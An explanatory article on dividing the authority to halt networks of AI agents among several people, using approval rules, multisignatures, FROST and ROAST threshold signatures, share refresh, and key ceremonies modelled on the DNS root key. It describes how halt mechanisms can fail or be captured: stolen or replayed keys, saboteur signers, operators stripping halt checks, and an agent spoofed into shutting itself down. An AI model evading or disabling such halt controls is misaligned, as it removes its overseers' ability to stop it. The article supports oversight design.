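# Threshold signatures and multi-party key ceremonies for distributing the authority to halt AI agents

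## What a root halt authority is, and why one holder is a risk

A root halt authority is the highest key or office whose valid order stops every AI agent that recognises it. If one person or company holds it, anyone who gains control of that holder can stop all the agents at once or keep them all running. Threshold signatures and key ceremonies divide this authority among several people. A threshold signature is a digital signature that a set number of people make jointly. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded session in which people create or use a critical key. Both methods come from outside AI. Key ceremonies, for example, protect the key at the top of the internet's domain name system (DNS). The published schemes for using them to halt AI agents are still proposals and prototypes.

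### Agents and halts

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses "agentic AI system" to mean one that can plan and carry out complicated tasks with little human involvement. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text, an agent also has direct access to tools such as browsers, file systems and outside services, so it can place an order as well as recommend one.

Suppose 300 firms run purchasing agents. Each agent watches its firm's stock, compares suppliers, places orders and pays from the firm's account. The agents deal with one another all day, so a fault in some of them can quickly affect all the firms. The firms therefore set up a joint office that may stop every agent in the network. The office holds one key, and every agent stops on an order signed with it. Each firm can still switch off its own agents, but no firm can overrule the office. The office's key is the root halt authority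 of this network.

A halt here is a command that stops an agent from acting. It works mainly on the software around the AI model. Perez points out that a model only emits requests, such as "pay this invoice", and a conventional program carries them out. If that program stops executing requests, the agent can do nothing further, even if the model keeps producing them. Orders the agent has already placed still stand, and people have to cancel them one by one. A halt also doesn't work on an agent whose operator has removed the check for halt commands from its program.

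Delegation also makes agents harder to halt. A hospital's purchasing agent may engage a second agent to book freight, and stopping only the purchasing agent would leave the freight agent running. Under *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal design of agent systems, revoking an agent's credentials also invalidates every credential derived from them, including those of its sub-agents.

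### Keys, signatures and trust anchors

The agents need a way to tell the office's orders from a stranger's. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone could halt a purchasing network with the same weakness.

Digital signatures solve this part of the problem. The office generates two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. It computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and the exact text of an order. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text and was made with the private key. Changing one character of the order makes the check fail. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key, or to forge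 a signature without the private key.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built a prototype that uses such signatures for decisions about halted agents. He attacked each of 200 freshly signed records in nine ways, including altering the evidence, signing with an unregistered key and swapping the signer's name. The checking program rejected all 1,800 attempts. Any working standard signature scheme should do this, so the test is better evidence about his code than about the security of a whole network.

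One of his attacks needed no forgery. A signature stays valid after it is used, so an eavesdropper could save a genuine restart order in March and send it again during a halt in June, which engineers call a replay. Fernandez's program guards against this by rejecting any record that is too old or whose identification number it has already accepted.

All of this assumes that each agent has the right public key. Another key can certify it, but the chain has to end in a trust anchor, a public key that a system accepts without further proof and uses to check everything else. In the example, each firm installs the office's public key when it sets up its agents. If an impostor later replaces that key with their own, the agents will stop on the impostor's orders and ignore the office's.

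Even with the right trust anchor, a signature proves only that someone used the private key. It does not show whether the office signed willingly or a thief signed instead. Fernandez says a single signature cannot defend against stolen keys, and recommends further measures such as requiring several signers.

### How one holder can fail

Suppose a faulty update makes the purchasing agents treat every price rise as a sign of shortage. They buy more, which pushes prices up and makes them buy more again. The office should halt the network within minutes. If the one employee who can use the key is asleep, the halt comes too late. It may not come at all if a supplier who profits from the buying has bribed that employee, or if the key is lost.

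A thief with a copy of the key could also halt the network when nothing is wrong, and hospitals would start to run short of supplies. Or the thief could wait for a proper halt and sign a restart before anyone has fixed the fault. Both the office and the thief can sign valid orders, and the agents cannot tell the two signers apart, so the thief can answer each halt with a restart.

A halt authority can fail in four ways: a wrongful halt, a wrongful restart, a needed halt that someone blocks, and a needed halt that comes too late. Capture means that someone not entitled to the authority controls it and can cause any of the first three failures. Paralysis means that the holders don't issue a needed halt in time because too few of them can or will act.

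People can fail to stop a machine even when anyone is allowed to. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once had the opposite concern. It did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall.

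The closest recent case of a broad halt through a single company came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until July 1. The government cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic said was narrow and already known. Whether the halt was wrongful depends on who was right. Either way, one order to one company interrupted a service that, by Perez's account, hundreds of millions of people used.

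### What happens when more people must sign

The 300 firms could require several people to sign an order before it is valid. Suppose, for illustration, that every signer must sign, that an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any given signer, and that an honest signer has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes. Suppose also that these chances are independent.

| Signers required | Attacker can halt or restart wrongly | Attacker can block a needed halt | Honest signers miss the ten minutes |
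|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 41% |

The attacker must control every signer to issue a wrongful order, so each added signer cuts the chance of success by a factor of twenty. But controlling any one signer is enough to block a halt, and a single signer who is on a flight can delay it. Adding signers therefore makes wrongful halts and restarts less likely, but makes blocked and late ones more likely.

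Assuming that signers fail independently overstates the scheme's security and availability. One attack may compromise all the signers who share an office, an employer or a make of phone, and one network outage can prevent them all from signing.

Spare signers ease the trade-off. If the firms name five people and accept a halt order from any three, two can be asleep without delaying a halt, and an attacker who wants to block one must win over three. This is a k-of-n quorum, a rule that an action is valid only if any k of n named holders act together. Sp
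are signers also make theft easier, because a thief who needs three keys has five people to try.

### The always/never dilemma

Military planners have struggled with the same trade-off since early in the nuclear age. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls it the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) explained to a US Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that deterrence depends on the country always being able to use its weapons when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, while safety requires that nobody ever set one off by accident or without authority.

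Preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons can conflict with keeping them ready for legitimate use. Letting lower-ranking commanders decide whether to use them makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal with a first strike, but it also raises the risk that a confused or disobedient officer will act alone. In the later Cold War the United States fitted some weapons near potential battlefields with Permissive Action Links, devices that left a weapon inert without proper authorisation. These make a stolen weapon harder to use, but they can also fail when a legitimate order arrives. Feaver concluded that no single solution is optimal and that the balance needs continual adjustment.

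The two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to carry out a critical step together, is a partial answer. An essay in War on the Rocks distinguishes the legal and political authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. The rule divides the physical ability, which makes it more likely that the weapons will be used only on a proper order, but it does not check a reckless order from the person entitled to give one. The rule is common throughout the chain of command, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), yet several nuclear-armed states concentrate the legal authority to order the weapons' use.

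This distinction does not apply to the purchasing agents. Their programs check only signatures, so anyone who can sign effectively has the authority to halt them. Dividing the key therefore divides more than the two-person rule does, but one court or government could still compel all the key holders at once.

Stopping purchasing agents is also usually reversible, unlike launching a missile, so firms could sensibly accept more false alarms than a nuclear commander could, and require fewer signers to halt than to restart. But there is a limit, because a root halt is by design the broadest halt available. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers, that the wider an intervention's effect, the more collateral damage it may cause.

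Feaver's testimony also gives a reason not to rely on cryptography alone. Past reviews of nuclear command found flawed equipment, but more often they found problems with rules and people. When superiors imposed very tight controls, subordinates tended to invent workarounds that their superiors did not know about or fully understand. The firms' key holders might do something similar if they tire of slow quorums, and leave copies of their keys with one colleague.

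### What exists today

Quorum systems already guard other critical actions. The best-documented example is the use of the DNS root key, and some blockchain projects let emergency councils freeze or change their systems. The halt switches now in use for AI agents belong to single companies and can stop only what those companies or their customers control. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a network of agents from many firms that one root halt key can stop.

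MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its own switch in November 2026. It cuts an agent off from its AI models at a gateway, but controls over devices, cloud systems and identities were still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). Under an internal OpenAI procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This rule favours halting when staff are unsure.

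Two proposals come closer to a shared authority. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Neither is a standard. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) would require every agent to run on a core program that contains a kill switch and that the agent cannot modify. Regional authorities under a single offline root key would certify the agents, and a board of human reviewers would decide high-risk matters by quorum. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) arranges agents and organisations in a tree. Any authority in the tree could sign a stop order for the branches below it, and only that authority or a higher one could lift a suspension. Howlett leaves open who should sit at the top, calling that a governance question that a protocol cannot settle.

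Some researchers have built working parts of such systems, though not always for a single root. *VERA* (2026) presents a design for withdrawing agents' authority across company boundaries. Its prototype lets each recipient check a withdrawal using signed evidence it already holds. An agent keeps running if it still has another valid source of authority. That is sensible when one business partner ends a contract, but in a root halt, one valid order has to override every other permission.

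Fernandez's prototype includes a quorum of human signers, each of whom adds a separate signature to the same record. With two signatures required, he simulated 2,000 attempts by an attacker who held one key, and the program accepted none. The quorum decides whether a halted agent may resume. Software halts the agent when it detects that the agent has drifted too far from its expected behaviour, so nobody has to sign first. This protects against wrongful restarts without slowing the halt, but only for faults that the software can detect.

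## Approval rules, multisignatures and threshold signatures: three ways to require several people

The 300 firms' joint office has three ways to require agreement from any three of its five key holders. Under an approval rule, a server holds the private key and signs an order once three holders have approved it. With a multisignature, each holder has a separate key, and every agent counts the signatures on an order. With a threshold signature, the holders have shares of a single key, and three of them must compute the signature together. The main difference is whether the server, the agents or the cryptography enforces the minimum of three.

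| Mechanism | Where the private key is | What enforces the quorum | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | Whole, on one server | The server's software | Take over the server or its administrator |
| Multisignature | Five separate keys, one per holder | Each agent's checking program | Steal three keys, or change the list of keys stored on the agents |
| Threshold signature | In five shares, never whole | The mathematics of signing | Steal three shares, or copy the key while someone is creating it |

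### A server that waits for approvals

An approval rule is the easiest of the three to build. The holders log in, read the proposed order and click a button to approve it, and the server signs the order after the third approval. The agents receive an ordinary signature from one key and need no information about the quorum.

Anthropic protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, with an approval rule it calls two-party control. According to its May 2025 report on its safeguards, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the same rule for model weights "and other sensitive resources".

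Such a rule makes one stolen password or one deceived employee much less useful to a thief, but it is weaker against insiders with more access. The security standard in the 2025 report is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The report also lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to the company's controls as work still to do.

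The joint office would have the same problem. Its server's administrator could change the required number from three to one, or copy the private key and sign orders on another computer. The agents would accept those orders because the signatures would be valid. The office could make this harder by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs only under set conditions. The quorum would then depend on that device and on whoever can reconfigure it.

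An approval rule may be enough for a company that halts only its own agents, since its administrators could probably stop those agents anyway. The 300 firms have less reason to accept one, because it would in practice let an administrator whom most of them have never met halt their agents.

### Counting separate signatures

With a multisignature, each agent stores the five holders' public keys and stops only when an order carries valid signatures from three of them. The office has no master key to steal. An attacker who takes over the office's server can delay orders but can't forge them, because the server only forwards signatures that the holders made elsewhere.

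Fernandez's prototype for restarting halted agents works this way. The signers' devices don't need to communicate with each other, and his program counts each person only once. Without that check, one dishonest holder could sign three times and be counted as a quorum.

The holders can sign in any order, so a halt takes effect as soon as the third-fastest of them responds. Designs that require people to sign in sequence are slower. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes signed tokens that record which people authorised an agent's work. For joint authorisation, the second person's token has to name the first person's, so the second person must wait for the first to sign. If each signer takes four minutes, three signing in sequence need twelve minutes, while three signing in parallel need four. This delay could matter a great deal in a halt, though it matters little when people approve a routine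 task.

The extra data is negligible. In Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, a public key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, so five keys and three signatures come to 352 bytes. Keeping the lists up to date is harder. When a holder retires, all 300 firms must update all their agents, and an agent that misses the update will still accept the retired holder's signature and reject the successor's. The update also needs protection, or an attacker could add three keys to the list. Fernandez's design therefore requires a signature for any change to the list of signers.

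### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures build on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The idea relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose that the private key is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to use it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 20 becomes 3. A dealer, the person who creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

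f(x) = 7 + 3x.

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10, holder 2 receives f(2) = 13 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 16. The key is the height of the line at zero, and nobody receives that point.

Any two holders can work out the height at zero by a method called Lagrange interpolation. They multiply each share by a weight, which depends only on which holders are taking part, and add the results. For holders 1 and 3 the weights are

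λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2 and λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = −1/2.

Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weights are therefore 3 × 9 = 27, which becomes 10, and −9, which becomes 8. The two holders compute

10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228,

and 228 is 13 × 17 + 7, so they recover the key, 7.

Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from the number 10 alone. It fits a key of 0 with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all 17 possible keys. The dealer chose the slope at random, so every key is still equally likely. A thief who steals this share still has only a one in 17 chance of guessing the key, however fast their computer is.

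To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Any two shares then reveal nothing about the key. In general, a k-of-n quorum needs a curve with k − 1 random coefficients. For real keys, the dealer uses a prime about 76 digits long instead of 17.

Secret sharing alone works well for storing a key, and the DNS root's operators use it in their disaster recovery plans. Signing is more dangerous because the holders would have to bring their shares together and rebuild the key on one machine, and anyone who controlled that machine could copy it. Threshold signing lets the holders sign without rebuilding the key.

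### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The dealer in the example knows that the key is 7. A dealer who keeps a copy of the key can halt or restart the network alone, whatever quorum the firms have set. A careless or hostile dealer could also hand out inconsistent shares, and the holders might find out only when they tried to issue a halt.

Verifiable secret sharing, in a version by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, lets the holders detect bad shares. The dealer publishes the key and the slope in disguised form, using a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. In this example, the dealer raises 8 to the power of each secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 103. The key 7 becomes 72, and the slope 3 becomes 100. The remainders repeat every 17 powers, so they fit the modulo 17 arithmetic of the shares.

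Holder 3, whose share is 16, disguises it in the same way and gets 13. The holder then uses the two published numbers to calculate what the disguised share should be, 72 × 100³, and again gets 13. The results match because 16 = 7 + 3 × 3. If the dealer had sent 15 instead, the holder would have got 66 when disguising it and reported the mismatch.

Anyone can undo the disguise in this small example by trying all 17 possibilities, but no publicly known method can undo it in a practical time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are of realistic size. Undoing it is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the security of the whole scheme depends on that problem being hard. The number 72 is also the public key, which the firms install in their agents.

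Feldman's check still leaves a dealer who knows the key. Distributed key generation gets rid of the dealer. Each holder draws a random line, gives every other holder a point on it, and adds up the points received. Suppose the three holders choose

2 + 5x, 9 + 4x and 13 + 11x.

Holder 1 has 7 from their own line and receives 13 and 7 from the others. These add up to 27, which is 10 modulo 17. The three lines add up to 24 + 20x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 17, so the holders end up with the same shares as before, but this time nobody has ever known that the key is 7.

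Practical protocols must also handle participants who cheat. *Pikachu* (2022), which protects blockchains by recording checkpoints in Bitcoin, uses a key generation method by Rosario Gennaro and colleagues in which participants complain about bad shares and the others continue. *Topos* (2022), which connects blockchains, goes further by letting honest participants identify cheats and exclude them without restarting.

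A halt office needs this kind of resilience less when it creates its key than when it signs, because it creates the key rarely, has weeks to prepare, and can repeat a failed attempt. During key creation, secrecy matters more than resilience. An attacker who controls three of the five devices on the day the key is created could sign orders for as long as the agents trust that key.

### Signing with FROST

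FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold signatures), which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020, is the best-specified way to sign with shares. *RFC 9591*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, describes it in enough detail for programmers to implement. The RFC represents the consensus of an internet research group and is not a formal standard. FROST can produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 programs accept, so agents that already check Ed25519 signatures would need no new code.

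The method builds on a type of signature named after Claus Schnorr. A single signer with private key s picks a secret random number r, called a nonce, for one use only. The signer disguises r to get a public number R, and then feeds R, the public key and the order into a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict or steer. The result is the challenge, c. The signature consists of R and

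z = r + c × s.

An agent checks the signature by disguising z and comparing the result with a value it computes from R, c and the public key. The agent doesn't need to know r or s.

Schnorr's formula only adds secret numbers together or multiplies them by public ones, so several people can each compute a part and add up the results. In *ROAST*, a conference talk, Ruffing says the main reason for wanting Schnorr signatures in Bitcoin is that they make advanced signing protocols easier to build.

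In FROST, a coordinator passes messages between the holders but has no secret information. Signing takes two rounds:

1. Each participating holder i picks two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends their disguised versions, called commitments, to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends each holder the order and the full list of commitments. Each holder computes the challenge c and a binding factor ρᵢ (explained below), and returns a signature share:

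zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ × ρᵢ + λᵢ × sᵢ × c.

Here sᵢ is the holder's share of the key and λᵢ is the Lagrange weight. The weighted key shares add up to the private key, so when the coordinator adds up the signature shares, the result is an ordinary Schnorr signature.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 from the example sign a halt. Holder 1 picks the nonces 2 and 4, holder 3 picks 5 and 1, and the hash function happens to give binding factors of 3 and 6 and a challenge of 5. Then

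z₁ = 2 + 4 × 3 + 10 × 10 × 5 = 514, which becomes 4, and

z₃ = 5 + 1 × 6 + 8 × 16 × 5 = 651, which becomes 5.

The coordinator adds these to get z = 9 and combines the commitments to get R = 61. An agent checks the order by disguising 9, which gives 76, and confirming that 61 × 72⁵ also leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 103. The key 7 never appears in the exchange, and the nonces hide each holder's share from the others.

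The binding factor fixes a weakness in some earlier schemes, where an attacker could open many signing sessions at once and combine the pieces into a signature on an order nobody had approved. Each holder computes it by hashing the public key, the order, all the commitments and the holder's own number. If any of these changes, so does the binding factor, so a signature share made for one order can't be used for another.

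A device that uses the same nonces several times can still expose its share of the key, because the other participants can treat its replies as simultaneous equations and solve for the share. A holder could cause this reuse by accident by restoring the device from an old backup. A compromised coordinator could also trick holders into signing the wrong order, by announcing a halt by phone and then sending the devices a restart order. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check the content of each message, which for a halt office means using devices that display the exact order before signing.

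The commitments in the first round don't depend on the halt order, so holders could deposit a stock of them in advance. A halt would then need only one message to each holder and one reply from each.

### When a signer sabotages a session

FROST needs every holder in a session to finish correctly. Suppose holder 3 wants the purchasing agents to keep running and returns 6 instead of 5. The total becomes 10, the agents' check gives 93 instead of 76, and the order is invalid. The coordinator can test each signature share against that holder's commitments and public information. Holder 3's disguised reply is 9 when it should be 14, so the coordinator knows whom to exclude from the next attempt.

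A missing reply is harder to deal with, because no calculation can show whether the holder is sabotaging the process or just has a poor connection. The coordinator has to choose how long to wait.

Some designers accept this weakness in return for speed. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023) describes FROST as trading robustness for efficiency. *Pikachu* accepts the trade because its participants would eventually earn money for signing. Such a payment is unlikely to sway a halt office's holder who has taken a supplier's bribe. Sabotage is also most likely when the office most needs a signature.

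Suppose two of the five holders are saboteurs. Only one of the ten possible groups of three is then entirely honest, so a coordinator that tries one group after another could fail nine times. If it instead drops everyone who takes longer than two minutes, it may drop an honest holder and have too few left.

*ROAST* (2022), by Tim Ruffing and four colleagues, solves this problem with a protocol that wraps FROST. The coordinator keeps a list of ready holders and starts a signing session whenever the list reaches three. A holder who returns a valid signature share sends new commitments with it and goes back on the list. A holder who hasn't answered stays off the list, so each saboteur can stall only one session.

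Suppose the holders are A to E, and D and E are the saboteurs. The coordinator starts a session with A, B and D, but D doesn't reply. A and B reply and return to the list, where E joins them, so a new session begins. E doesn't reply either. A and B reply again, C becomes available, and these three complete the signature without the coordinator ever having to decide that anyone was too slow.

ROAST starts new signing sessions while others are still open, so it works only with a signature scheme that remains secure when sessions overlap. The scheme must also be able to identify bad signature shares, and it must have one preparatory round and one signing round. FROST meets all these conditions.

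With n holders and a quorum of k, ROAST needs at most n − k + 1 sessions, which is three for the office. The reduction is much larger for big groups. One hundred people can form about 3 × 10²⁶ groups of 67, but ROAST needs at most 34 sessions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) reports a benchmark in which a 67-of-100 quorum signed in three seconds. Schacher (2024) later added ROAST to Thetacrypt, a collection of threshold cryptography programs. Waking the holders and persuading them that a halt is necessary would take far longer than the computation.

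ROAST can't produce a signature if three of the five holders refuse. It also depends on a coordinator, and a hostile one could block signing by doing nothing. The office could run several coordinators, or use a version of FROST that Connolly and colleagues outline, in which the holders message one another directly.

A multisignature avoids most of this machinery. Any three valid signatures make a valid order, and an invalid signature from a fourth holder does not affect the order. This is a substantial advantage for an authority that must act quickly while some of its members may be hostile.

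### Refreshing shares and changing holders

Threshold signatures are stronger when a key has to stay in use for a long time. A thief might steal one share in January, another in May and a third in September. Share refresh, also known as proactive secret sharing, protects against this by replacing all the shares without changing the key.

To refresh the shares in the example, the holders jointly create a random line that passes through zero, say 5x. Each holder adds the matching value on that line to their existing share, so the shares 10, 13 and 16 become 15, 6 and 14. Holders 1 and 3 can still recover the key, because 10 × 15 + 8 × 14 = 262, which becomes 7. A thief who took holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would compute 10 × 10 + 8 × 14 = 212, which becomes 8, the wrong key.

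If the office refreshes its shares every month, a thief must steal three of them within the same month. This protection depends on the holders deleting their old shares, including any in backups. A holder who misses a refresh cannot use their share until the others help repair it, so frequent refreshes can also increase the risk of having too few usable shares to sign.

A similar procedure lets the office change its holders or the size of its quorum. In the example, the weighted shares of holders 1 and 3 are 15 and 9, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. Each of them treats the weighted share as a new secret and splits it among the new holders, who add up the pieces they receive. The new holders then have shares of the same key. The public key is still 72, so the 300 firms don't need to change their agents.

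The old shares still work with one another, however. If three former holders secretly kept theirs, they could sign valid orders years later, and nobody can prove that a former holder has deleted a share. Changing holders this way suits ordinary retirements, but after a suspected theft of three shares, the office would have to replace the public key on every agent. With a multisignature, removing former holders from the agents' lists makes their keys useless, but the agents must be updated every time a holder changes.

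### Who signed the order?

After a wrongful halt, the firms will want to know who signed the order. With a multisignature, the order carries three signatures that anyone can match to three holders' keys. The holders could still say that someone stole their keys, but investigators would know where to start.

A plain threshold signature doesn't show who signed. Whether holders 1 and 2 or holders 1 and 3 take part, the result is an ordinary signature under the same public key. Cryptocurrency developers often want this property. In *ROAST*, a post for the company Blockstream, Ruffing, Jin and Nick explain that payments are harder to track when jointly controlled ones look like all the others. Holders of a halt key might also welcome anonymity because it protects them from retaliation, but the firms would lose a deterrent against abuse.

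The coordinator could log who took part in each session. The log would help with honest mistakes, but three conspiring holders could run FROST among themselves and leave no record at the office. FROST2, a faster variant, drops FROST's guarantee that the holders who begin a session are the ones who produce the signature, so Connolly and colleagues advise against it. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen its security.

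Accountable threshold schemes are a compromise. In some, anyone can work out from the signature which holders made it. In others, the signature looks anonymous to the public, but someone with a special tracing key can identify the signers. The firms could give the tracing key to an auditor, or divide it among several. The holders' names would then normally stay private, but the tracing key would also need protecting.

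### Keys that have to last for years

FROST's security depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. If someone learned to solve it, they could calculate the private key 7 from the public key 72 and sign any order alone. Dividing the private key among several holders wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need to bribe or rob any of them. The same attack would work on an approval server or a multisignature that used Ed25519 keys.

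A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the problem, and Connolly and colleagues state that FROST is not designed to resist one. Cryptographers have therefore developed post-quantum schemes, which use different mathematics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised several, including a signature scheme called ML-DSA.

Switching has recently become more urgent. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the announcement does not show that anyone can break Schnorr signatures or Ed25519. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years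 away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

A root halt key may need to stay in service for a decade. The danger is that some agents will still trust the old public key when it becomes possible to forge its signatures. Collecting halt orders now to break them later gains an attacker nothing, because the orders contain no secrets. To guard against forgery, an office that creates a key now should either start with a post-quantum scheme or make sure it can replace the key on every agent, including those that their owners rarely update.

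Changing an approval rule or a multisignature to ML-DSA is fairly simple. The holders get new keys and the agents get a new checking program. The signatures are larger, at about 3,300 bytes each for the middle security level, but an order with three of them is still only about ten kilobytes.

Threshold signing is harder. An ML-DSA signer sometimes has to discard a finished attempt and try again, because publishing it would leak information about the private key. Holders who sign jointly must agree on whether to discard an attempt, without revealing the numbers that made it unsafe. Researchers have published threshold versions of ML-DSA, but some are practical only for small groups, and all have had much less time in use than FROST. NIST has issued a call for threshold schemes so that cryptographers can study the candidates before it recommends any.

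Newer schemes can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in service. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), it takes a few hours against a reduced version of the scheme, so anyone can confirm it by running the code and checking whether it recovers the keys.

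The office could give each holder both an Ed25519 key and an ML-DSA key, and have the agents require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both schemes, but a holder who lost either key could no longer help to issue a halt. A multisignature can do this with existing standard schemes, so it is the more cautious choice for a root halt key created at the end of 2026, unless the firms expect to change holders often and have no reliable way to update their agents.

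## How the DNS root key ceremony works

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Its designers gave it little protection against forgery, so an attacker who altered an answer could send a bank's customers to a copy of the bank's website. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let software detect answers altered in transit. The signatures do not show who owns a name, as PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains, so a fraudster's own website can still pass the check.

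DNS signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the list that tells computers where to find .com, .org and every other top-level domain. The company Verisign signs this list with a Zone Signing Key, which it replaces every quarter. The Key Signing Key (KSK) signs the Zone Signing Key. Resolvers, the programs that look up names for users, store the public half of the KSK as their trust anchor. To check example.org, a resolver uses the KSK to check Verisign's key, Verisign's key to check the .org key, and the .org key to check the key for example.org. A thief with the private half of the KSK could certify their own signing key and forge answers for any name.

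Most zone operators manage both of their zone's keys. For the root, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the KSK and Verisign for the Zone Signing Key, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN's affiliate PTI runs the ceremonies as part of a set of duties known as IANA, and publishes its rules under that name. Nobody who helps control one key may help control the other.

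### The people and the locks

PTI keeps the KSK at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) by Kim Davies, PTI's president. At each site the key is stored inside hardware security modules (HSMs). These devices are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

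Each site has a ceremony room containing a cage with two safes. One safe holds the HSMs, and the other holds deposit boxes, each containing a smart card or similar credential that helps switch on an HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among five groups of people.

| Role | Appointed per site | Needed to use the key | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
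| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 | 1 | The rooms, together with a witness, and a guard key that fits every deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least 2 | 1 | The rooms, together with the administrator |
| Controller of the equipment safe | 2 | 1 | The combination of the safe with the HSMs |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 2 | 1 | The combination of the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto Officer | 7 | 3 | The second key to their own deposit box |

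Reaching and using the key therefore takes at least seven people. A normal signing ceremony needs nine, because the procedure also requires a second witness and a system administrator.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the Crypto Officers to come from separate organisations that are not affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Each officer may serve only one site, so there are 14 in all. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name and country. They currently come from 13 countries, including Chile, Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and Iceland, and only one is listed under the United States. Under PTI's practice statement, officers serve limited terms, but one has served since 2010. No contract obliges them to attend.

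PTI designed these combinations so that, if 5% of the people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to misuse the key is below one in a million. With two people in each of the four staff roles, the arithmetic is easy to reproduce. The chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and this has to happen in all four roles. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Together these give

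0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in three million.

Assuming independence again understates the risk, because the people in the four staff roles work for PTI or ICANN, whose managements are closely linked. If those managements wanted to misuse the key, only the officers could stop them, and the chance of finding three officers willing to help would be about one in 270.

### One ceremony from start to finish

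Before the ceremony, Verisign sends PTI a file containing the public keys it plans to use in the next quarter, known as a key signing request. PTI's staff prepare a script that lists every step. The signing computer has no network connection, so they carry the file to it on removable media. The ceremony then runs roughly as follows:

1. The administrator and an internal witness open the ceremony room and the cage, which neither can enter alone. They escort the officers and any outside witnesses in.
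2. One controller opens the equipment safe, and the staff take out an HSM in a sealed, numbered bag. The other controller opens the credentials safe.
3. The administrator's guard key and an officer's own key together open that officer's deposit box. Each officer takes out a sealed bag with their credential.
4. Three officers' credentials go into the HSM one at a time, with a PIN where the device asks for one. The HSM is now active, and enough officers to make up the quorum must stay in the room until someone switches it off.
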